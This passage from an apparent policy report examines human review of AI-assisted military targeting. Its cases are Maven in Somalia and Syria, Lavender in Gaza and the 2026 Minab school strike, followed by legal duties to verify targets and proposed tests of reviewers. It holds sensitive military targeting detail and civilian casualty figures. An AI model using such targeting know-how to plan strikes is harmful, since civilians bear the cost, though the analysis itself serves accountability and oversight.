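Chance could also have played a part, since the Air Force listed only 156 missions against time-sensitive targets in the whole month. If there were four serious incidents and the British led half the shifts, all four would fall on American shifts one time in 16, even if both groups were equally careful. Fyfe's account is still useful evidence that the person in charge can greatly affect how a small cell works.

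### Somalia: more strikes and looser rules

Project Maven's image-recognition software arrived at Baledogle, a base for US special forces in Somalia, in December 2017. It marked objects in drone video and did much less than the later Maven Smart System. Colin Carroll, who led the software's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars (Shabibi, 2026, *Maven's dawn*).

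Shabibi wrote the article for Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian harm, and The Intercept published a version of it. The table shows Airwars' figures for alleged US strikes in the two years before and after the software arrived, as given in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026).

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
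| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Deaths rose mostly because there were more strikes. At the old rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from the extra strikes, and the other 19 came from the rise in deaths per strike.

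Even the apparent rise in risk per strike, from 1 in 7 to 1 in 5, may be chance. With so few strikes, a gap at least that large would appear about a quarter of the time if the risk had not changed.

Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had also relaxed the rules for strikes in part of Somalia by designating it an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had previously required near certainty that they would not harm civilians. This change alone could have increased both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike.

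Strikes in Somalia later rose even faster, from 21 in 2024 to at least 125 in the first year of Trump's second term, according to counts by the think tank New America reported in ProPublica's *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (2026). Maven had reached Somalia years earlier, so the increase can't be due to its arrival.

It is unclear how much anyone used Maven at first, since drone analysts in Somalia soon gave up on the early version. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes involved AI, so researchers can't tell which ones began with a Maven detection.

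The Intercept version of *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) concludes that there is no evidence for advocates' claims that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a fair reading of the figures, but they don't show that Maven made things worse either. It could have prevented some deaths in a campaign that was becoming more dangerous for other reasons.

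The military's own count of civilian casualties is of little help. According to The Intercept (2020), US Africa Command acknowledged only two civilian casualties, a woman and a child killed in April 2018, from more than a decade of airstrikes and raids in Somalia. Yet its internal documents listed seven reports from the first half of 2019 alone alleging that American and allied attacks had killed or wounded at least 18 civilians. A command that accepts so few reports has little chance to learn which strikes it was wrong to approve.

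A 2019 strike in Syria shows more clearly how a detection can lead to a death. US special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, in Barisha, and most of their sensors were pointed at the compound. Maven detected a vehicle about 300 meters away that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and severed the arm of a third, who gave his name as Barakat. He told NPR that the three were farm workers on their way home. Shabibi reports that the US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review.

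If Barakat told the truth, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was deciding that the people inside were hostile. The commander had to make that decision in the middle of a raid. Without the detection, the men might have driven home unnoticed.

### Gaza: the dispute over 20 seconds

The best-known claim about hurried approvals comes from the war in Gaza. Israel's military has used software called Gospel to propose buildings as targets and Lavender to help identify suspected members of armed groups. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that an officer might spend 20 seconds on each one, mainly to check that the target was male. They also said the army knew from a sample check that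 Lavender had wrongly identified about 10 percent of the people it marked.

Israel's military denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also doubt that reviews took only seconds.

The two sides may be describing different parts of the same process. An officer might have spent 20 seconds adding a man to a list, after which others had to find him, estimate the civilian harm and approve the strike. Or some officers may have skipped an independent examination that the rules required. The military's statement describes what analysts had to do, so it can't establish what they did, and six officers' accounts can't establish what happened in every unit.

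Even if the 20-second figure is right, a shortage of people is unlikely to be the reason the checks were so short. Checking 37,000 names for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours, so ten officers working 12 hours a day could finish in less than two days. At five minutes per name, the same ten officers would need about 26 days, which is a long time for a military that wants to strike immediately but does not require a large staff. If 10 percent of the names were wrong, the list contained about 3,700 mistakes, and an officer would catch few of them by checking that the target was male.

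The number of deaths in Gaza doesn't measure how accurate Lavender was. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order on the first day of the war had let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that each endangered up to 20 civilians. Under that rule, officers could have killed thousands of civilians even with a perfectly accurate list of militants. Deaths from strikes on buildings don't measure Gospel's accuracy either, because it might correctly identify a building that an armed group uses while families are still living upstairs.

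### Iran, 2026: a school recorded as a military site

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab. It reportedly killed at least 175 people, about 120 of them children, according to a letter from 25 senators published by Senator Schiff's office (2026). Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults. The school was next to an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base, and its building had once been part of the base.

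Most of what outsiders know about the cause comes from unnamed people familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported a preliminary finding that the United States was responsible. Officers at Central Command had reportedly created the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

One person told The Washington Post (2026) that the school building was an approved target that the military had identified as a factory. Later accounts describe the site as a naval facility. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that satellite images showed at least six precise strikes inside the base and a seventh that appeared to hit the school directly. This suggests that the missile went where officers had aimed it and that they were wrong about what was there.

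#### Chances to catch the mistake

The senators' letter cites press reports that an analyst noted as early as 2019 that the site seemed to have become a school. But the analyst entered the remark in a digital tool that was not connected to the authoritative targeting database. Others reviewed the site several times over the following years, but nobody updated the database.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes a Los Angeles Times report, traces the problem to a database built in the 1980s that still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. As in the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the government already had the information that would have stopped the strike.

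The next chance came during planning for the war, when the target-development platform displayed repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which cites CNN. Cohen writes in a later CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that senior commanders bypassed the warnings. Two of his sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

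A fresh look at the site would probably have been enough to identify the school. Maps had marked the building as a school since at least 2013, ProPublica reported, and an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* says a simple internet search could have revealed the school. An online map would have given officers a good reason to hold the target until they had newer images, though it would not have been proof, since an enemy could label a barracks as a school.

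They apparently had time for this, because the senators write that the administration spent weeks planning the war. Spending ten minutes looking up each of the first day's roughly 1,000 targets would have taken about 167 hours, which a cell of 20 could have done in one long day. Resolving the doubtful cases would have taken longer, especially if many of the records were old. Even so, it's hard to blame this mistake on reviewers having only seconds for each target.

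The military also has an optional step called target vetting, in which intelligence staff check the information behind a target. The Decoder reports that it remains unclear whether Central Command requested vetting. One former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable to skip vetting for the first day of a new campaign. But vetting staff who looked only at the authoritative database would have found the same wrong entry.

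#### What the software did

Semafor's sources blame people rather than AI, and officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause. The public evidence mostly supports them. The wrong entry was years old, human analysts had failed to correct it, and the platform's warnings were correct. If commanders ignored those warnings, their mistake was the opposite of automation bias, though they apparently acted from haste rather than distrust of the software.

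Semafor goes further and suggests that AI would be unlikely to make such an error, but that depends on what data the software uses. A program that uses only the targeting database would repeat the wrong label, while one that also compares each entry with public maps might flag the school for a person to check. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that they wanted such a check.

It isn't publicly known whether Maven Smart System proposed the school as a target. The Decoder reports that Maven's language model suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but Defense One describes the model as only an interface. Even if the software did rank the school, the underlying mistake was already in the database. Faster software can make an old mistake more dangerous, because a command can strike more targets from its old records before anyone has checked those records.

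#### An investigation that few people could read

The investigating officer submitted a report to Central Command in April. In May, Admiral Cooper said the inquiry was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In mid-July, the senators were still asking for the report.

Cohen reported that commanders had not ordered the usual third stage of damage assessment, in which Defense Intelligence Agency analysts review all relevant images and other intelligence. A US official replied that the investigation was meant to replace that stage and was taking longer because the failures went back years. According to CNN's sources, only a handful of officers could see the investigators' interviews with the people involved in the strike. Targeteers preparing further strikes on Iran therefore couldn't use those interviews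 to look for similar mistakes in their own files.

### Staff cut by policy

The Pentagon had also dismissed many of the staff who worked to prevent such strikes. In 2022 it adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm and assigned around 200 people to it, including about 30 at a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. Former personnel told ProPublica that around 90 percent of this effort is gone. If staff numbers fell by the same share, about 180 people have left the work, nine times the number in the XVIII Airborne Corps' cell. The cuts included Central Command's team.

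These cuts came from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's emphasis on "lethality", and ProPublica doesn't suggest that software had taken over the work. Hegseth also fired the services' top military lawyers, whom he had called "roadblocks". Even with the best software, a cell of 20 would have had fewer specialists to consult.

Former personnel told ProPublica that under the old arrangements they would have started mapping where ordinary Iranians lived and moved, and checking and updating the no-strike list, months before the war. It is still unclear whether the school was on that list. If it wasn't, a software search of the list would not have found it.

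These specialists would plausibly have found the school, since finding schools was part of their job. But some of the people making this claim lost their posts, and the wrong entry went uncorrected during the roughly two years when the program was fully staffed. The specialists may not have examined Minab then, because nobody had yet ordered detailed planning for a campaign against Iran. Critics of the program argued that the laws of war and existing targeting procedures already protected civilians, and that more oversight could make commanders hesitate. After Minab, it is hard to argue that the existing procedures were enough. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions.

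The shortage of targeteers predates these cuts. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades when the military focused on counterterrorism. By 2017 he could barely find people to fill the posts. Maven Smart System did not exist yet, so software can't have caused the shortage, but a military without enough targeteers has a strong reason to buy software meant to replace them.

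### What the missing records could settle

Strike and casualty figures leave out the target nominations that reviewers rejected. Without those numbers, nobody can calculate what share of wrong nominations a cell caught. Investigators also concentrate on strikes that killed many people. They are much less likely to hear about a missile that hit an empty warehouse by mistake, or about an analyst who noticed a playground and stopped a strike.

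The Human Rights Activists News Agency, a US-based monitoring group, had counted more than 1,200 civilian deaths in Iran by March 10, but its figure combines deaths from American and Israeli strikes. Dividing it by the number of targets the United States hit would therefore not be a reliable way to judge American reviewers.

Records of individual approvals would provide details missing from these totals. For Iraq, they could show how many targets the British-led shifts turned down. For Somalia, they could show which of the 153 strikes began with a Maven detection and whether an analyst confirmed it. For Gaza, records of how long each officer kept a file open, and of any later checks, could largely settle the argument about 20 seconds.

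For Iran, the most useful number would be how often a warning about old intelligence led someone to recheck the target. Suppose 300 of the first 1,000 targets carried a warning. If reviewers rechecked 290 of them, the school was one of ten they did not recheck, and the safeguard usually worked. If they rechecked none, the warnings did not affect approvals, and the review was nominal for that kind of mistake.

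## What approval has to include and how to test it

Before the strike on the school in Minab, commanders reportedly bypassed warnings that their intelligence was old. Whether they had the right to do so is partly a legal question, governed mainly by Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Anyone who plans or decides on an attack must do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is a military objective. They must also take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods to avoid or minimize civilian harm. If it becomes apparent that the target isn't military, or that the civilian harm would be excessive, they must call off the attack.

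### The duty to verify

States generally take "feasible" to mean practicable in the circumstances at the time, considering both military and humanitarian factors. A second look at the parked radar truck is probably feasible if a drone can take it in two minutes, but it may not be if the radar is already helping a missile crew fire at an aircraft.

The United States never ratified the Protocol, so Article 57 doesn't bind it as a treaty, but the Pentagon accepts a similar duty in its legal manual. The original 2015 manual stated that no rule stopped commanders from acting on the information they had "in doubtful cases", according to Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023). In July 2023 the Pentagon added the presumption of civilian status and a section on feasible precautions to verify targets. Its general counsel, Caroline Krass, stressed in Just Security's *Department of Defense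 Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* that commanders could still act "at the speed of relevance", using good-faith assessments of the information available. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War*, found the changes significant but confusing to implement.

Lawyers judge a commander by what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time, not by what later turned out to be true. In 1948 a US tribunal at Nuremberg applied this standard to General Lothar Rendulic, who had devastated northern Norway because he expected Soviet troops to pursue him. They didn't, but the tribunal acquitted him on that charge because he had honestly believed the danger was real.

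The test protects an officer who strikes a school if all the evidence a careful staff could obtain pointed to a barracks. It gives much less protection to an officer who ignored evidence within easy reach. A warning on the screen counts as available information even if nobody reads it.

The law is less settled on how sure a reasonable commander must be. *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019) rejects the common idea of a fixed threshold of certainty, partly because militaries don't choose targets that way. On a more flexible view, evidence that justifies firing at a suspected launcher in an empty desert might be too weak if the same vehicle were next to a school.

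### Tested software and trusted staff

None of these rules requires whoever approves a strike to examine the target personally. Article 57 applies to "those who plan or decide", so several people can share the work. CNN reported in May 2026 that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but places no explicit limits on where they can use AI in the process. Some lawyers argue that the rules on precautions don't require human judgment at all. They could add that if a general may rely on an analyst with a good record, the general should also be allowed to rely on software with a good test score.

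One answer is that the general relies on more than the analyst's record, because the analyst also follows written standards, which ran to 230 pages in 2016 (Aftergood, 2016, *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy*). But software can follow standards too, and may do so more consistently than a tired analyst. The comparison with staff therefore shows that relying on software can be lawful, but it does not show that approving the software's nominations without examining them is enough.

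The duty to verify applies to each target, but a test score gives only an average. If a detector is right 98 percent of the time in tests, an officer who approves 1,000 of its nominations can expect about 20 to be wrong but doesn't know which ones. If a five-second look at the video would expose 15 of them, the officer can't claim to have done everything feasible by citing the test. But if the images are so poor that a person would do no better than the software, requiring someone to look at them adds delay without protecting anyone.

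Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) questions whether people have meaningful control if they approve the final output without scrutinizing the data and assumptions behind it. That concern is much weaker if an analyst has already checked the target against separate evidence.

In *Testing the Limits* (2026), Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, and the lawyer Jessica Dorsey argue that better software can also raise the legal standard for judging an attack when it makes additional precautions feasible. They cite a Pentagon claim that an AI assistant cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97 percent in an Army exercise. Nobody has independently verified this, and they point out that a faster check isn't necessarily a better one. But if the claim is true, a check that once took 100 minutes would take three, and a commander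 would have trouble arguing that there was no time for it.

The same reasoning applies to a command that creates its own time pressure. A missile crew about to fire leaves an officer little choice, but planners decide how many fixed targets to strike on the first day of a war. If they choose 1,000 and can check only 600, they could strike the other 400 on the second day, unless waiting would be dangerous.

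Shoker and Dorsey want states to prove before deployment that their systems can work within the law. The tests would cover the operators, the command structure and the pace of operations as well as the model, since a model that does well on a benchmark may do badly when people have only seconds to judge its output. Testing would delay useful software, which is a serious drawback in a war. But without the tests, a commander can't know whether the people and software together are as reliable as the staff they replaced.

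### Safeguards and what they cost

Effective review takes more than having an approver. Faas and colleagues cite a theory that someone overseeing an AI needs four things: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognize a problem, self-control, which fatigue can weaken, and the motivation to do the job properly. Most safeguards for targeting cells supply only one or two of these, and much of the evidence for those safeguards comes from other kinds of work.

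The software could hide its label at first so that reviewers form their own view. An analyst would see the yellow box, type in what the object is and only then see the word "radar". If the two answers differed, a second analyst would look. At 20 extra seconds each, 1,000 nominations would take about five and a half more hours of work, so a cell handling that many an hour would need six more people. The cell could save labor by doing this only for targets it was about to approve. The preliminary findings on people who decide before they see an AI's answer support hiding the label, but the West Point experiment can't confirm them because it had no group that saw the answer first. Hiding the label would not help with a risk score for a man, because the analyst would have nothing to look at.

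Commanders could also reserve more time for cases with higher expected harm. Suppose 50 of 1,000 nominations are near homes or schools, and each gets 20 minutes of review. That takes 1,000 of the 1,200 minutes that a cell of 20 has in an hour, leaving under 13 seconds for each of the others. The cell would have to slow down, dismiss most of the others quickly or get more people. Militaries already send high-harm strikes to senior officers, but that doesn't prove the extra review catches errors. Commanders could also misjudge which cases need more time. The school in Minab was in the database as a military site, so a harm estimate based on that record could have been too low for the school to get extra review. Targets based on older intelligence should therefore also get more time.

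A cap on each reviewer's hourly approvals would prevent a command from raising its rate by rushing reviewers. If the cap were 12, which allows five minutes per approval, 20 reviewers could approve at most 240 targets an hour. Dismissals needn't count toward the cap because they are safer for civilians. No experiment has identified the right number, and reviewers could spend the five minutes without checking anything useful. The evidence for limiting shift length is weaker than one might expect, because the Navy personnel who searched sonar images continued to perform well through a night without sleep.

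Commanders are likely to lift a cap when the pressure is greatest. Probasco and colleagues cite reporting that Israel used its targeting software with extensive oversight before October 2023 and then changed its policy. "We didn't go through them one by one," a source said of the later period. If the cap were built into the software, and only a named senior officer could lift it by giving a written reason, there would at least be a record of who lifted it and why.

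Qualification exams would test people's knowledge before they join a cell. Probasco and colleagues propose classes and practical experience, followed by rigorous exams, for people who use software that supports lethal decisions. They call a program at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency an early leader in certifying users. If the course took five days, like the one for collateral damage analysts, a cell of 20 would spend a combined 100 working days on it. The West Point results are only weak evidence that training helps, because the cadets and civilians differed in more than their training.

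If 10 of the 100 nominations in such an exam are wrong, a candidate who approves everything scores 90 percent. Examiners should therefore set separate pass marks for rejecting wrong nominations and approving sound ones.

Individual qualifications don't show whether a unit works well together. Probasco and colleagues want commanders to certify whole units frequently, if not continuously, because conditions change, and to share performance records with data scientists. They also propose an AI safety officer in each unit who would report incidents. New versions of Maven Smart System (MSS) came out about every 90 days during development. At that rate, a 20-person cell that spent two days recertifying after each new version would lose a total of around 160 working days a year. The argument for frequent certification is based on known changes in performance, such as the algorithm that soldiers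 saw getting worse as the weather changed, and not yet on any comparison of certified and uncertified units.

The last safeguard is the authority to stop a strike. Article 57 already makes this a legal duty for planners and commanders, but the person who notices the problem may be a junior analyst. A command could therefore let anyone in the cell hold a target for ten minutes while someone checks it. If staff needlessly held one nomination in 100, a cell handling 1,000 an hour would have ten false holds an hour, and a few mobile targets might escape.

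The officer who doubted the Belgrade target had some knowledge and plenty of motivation, but all he could do was phone people, and they misunderstood him. The authority to hold the target could have made a difference. The rejections by British-led shifts in Iraq also suggest that using such authority can help, though those shifts also had stricter rules. Commanders have to protect people who use this authority, because an analyst who is reprimanded for one mistaken hold probably won't order another.

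### Measuring whether review is nominal

A command can test its reviewers by planting wrong target nominations in an exercise. The organizers know what is on the range, so they can label a water tanker "radar", shift a coordinate by 300 meters or attach a ten-year-old record to a building. Reviewers should know that the exercise contains errors but not how many. The exercise needs several kinds of error, because reviewers who catch every mislabeled tanker may still miss outdated records.

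Suppose reviewers reject 4 of 100 planted errors and 3 of 100 sound nominations. A simple measure of what they add is

*share of wrong nominations rejected − share of sound nominations rejected*

The figure here is 1 percentage point. Zero would mean the reviewers couldn't tell wrong nominations from sound ones, and 100 would mean they sorted them perfectly. With a sample of this size, chance could have affected the result, but the true figure is unlikely to be above about 6.

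| Reviewers | Wrong nominations rejected | Sound nominations rejected | Difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who rejects every fifth nomination without looking | 20 percent | 20 percent | 0 |
| The reviewers in this example | 4 percent | 3 percent | 1 |
| US Navy personnel searching sonar images | 73 to 79 percent | 17 to 22 percent | 51 to 62 |
| Careful reviewers (hypothetical) | 90 percent | 3 percent | 87 |

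In real use, if 50 of 1,000 nominations were wrong, the reviewers in the example would reject two of the wrong ones and nearly 30 good ones. Of the roughly 970 targets they approved, 48 would be wrong, or 4.95 percent, compared with 5 percent without review. Their overall rejection rate of about 3 percent wouldn't reveal that they had barely reduced the share of wrong targets.

Errors in the exercise should be about as rare as they are in real operations, because people are more likely to miss errors when they are rare. If one nomination in 20 is wrong, testing reviewers on 100 errors takes 2,000 nominations. A cell of 20 people who divided the nominations and spent five minutes on each would finish in one long day, a little over eight hours.

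Airports use a similar method during normal screening, with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. Doing this in a war would be much more dangerous, because a planted target could lead to a real strike if nobody removed it in time. Replaying old cases to reviewers who don't know the outcome would be safer.

Viewing times are easier to collect, since the software can record when a reviewer opens and closes a file. They are more useful for catching bad reviews than for confirming good ones. If an officer approves a target in four seconds and its video takes 30 seconds to watch, the officer didn't watch all of it. But if a file stays open for ten minutes, the reviewer may have been studying it or may have left the desk. Recording which evidence the reviewer opened would help. Investigators also need the times for everyone who handled the target, not just the approver.

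Neither method measures how many mistakes a cell made in a war. To estimate that, a separate team would have to re-examine a random sample of approvals, including strikes that nobody complained about. Suppose the team sampled 300 of the 13,000 targets that US forces struck in Iran in 38 days and spent two hours on each. Four people could finish in less than four weeks. If they found 15 wrong targets, the error rate among approvals would probably be between 3 and 8 percent, or roughly 400 to 1,050 wrong targets among the 13,000.

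The team would also need to sample the rejected nominations. If 5 percent of the approved nominations and 6 percent of the rejected ones were wrong, the reviewers had barely separated wrong nominations from correct ones. If 60 percent of the rejected ones were wrong, the reviewers had caught real mistakes, and most of their rejections were correct.

The team would need evidence beyond what the first reviewers used, or it could repeat their mistakes. It also helps to choose the sample and save the images before the strikes, because a destroyed building is harder to identify.

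Finding people for this may be difficult. Shoker and Dorsey cite a Pentagon report that staff at the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence fell from roughly 40 to nine during 2025. The Pentagon has also asked to cut its operational testing office's budget by two-thirds, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

Commanders may not want the results either. Once a commander learns that reviewers reject 4 percent of wrong nominations and 3 percent of sound ones, relying on that cell would be hard to defend as reasonable, because those figures are now part of the information available to the commander. An outside office should therefore run the tests, and commanders shouldn't be able to opt out.

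### Rules in 2025 and 2026

Official standards mostly set a goal without specifying the measures needed to meet it. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, compares several. NATO's principles, revised in July 2024, call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility, and Britain's rules of November 2024 call for "appropriate human oversight". In September 2025, 42 states made a joint statement to the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons. That group deals with weapons that select and attack targets without further human action, so much of the software in a targeting cell is outside its main subject.

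The United States has a similar gap. Defense Department Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but doesn't cover decision-support systems. The 2026 defense act, now law, increases congressional oversight of autonomous weapons, according to Lawfare, and calls for a standard way to assess the Pentagon's AI models, according to the Institute for Law & AI. These provisions deal with weapons and models more than with the people who review targets. A Biden-era memorandum called for training and independent review but let agencies waive its safeguards, and Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* describes the memorandum's fate as uncertain.

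Congress is considering stronger rules in the 2027 defense bill. The Senate committee's version covers AI used in targeting as well as autonomous weapons. According to Just Security, it would sort systems into two tiers of risk, each with its own level of human judgment, and require that personnel be trained to question, override or disengage the software. It would also require tests in realistic conditions. Liang adds that systems would have to record the data and logic behind target selection, and that the Pentagon would have to log failures and near misses.

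The House version leaves more to the Pentagon, which it would order to update Directive 3000.09 to cover systems that influence decisions about force. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* quotes committee language that includes target development and weaponeering. According to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026), the full House had passed its bill by mid-October 2026, while the Senate text was still the committee's version. The two chambers would still have to agree on a final bill.

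Meanwhile, the executive branch is changing its own rules. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive, Liang reported. The Air Force added civilian-harm requirements to its targeting doctrine, according to its *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026). But Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon had approved a separate targeting doctrine in April without disclosing it. SoftwareSeni's *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target*, a software company's summary of that report, describes a shift from approving each strike in advance to supervising the software's recommendations with a veto. The doctrine remains unreleased, so outsiders can't check this description. If it is accurate, the change is important because a strike that would have waited for a distracted officer's approval would now go ahead unless the officer vetoed it.

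Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Senate bill would require much more than approval, but Just Security notes that the proposals don't settle how much time, information or independence a reviewer needs. They also give little guidance on what a successful test should show. Depending on how the Pentagon designed the tests, a cell that rejected 4 percent of wrong nominations and 3 percent of sound ones might still pass.
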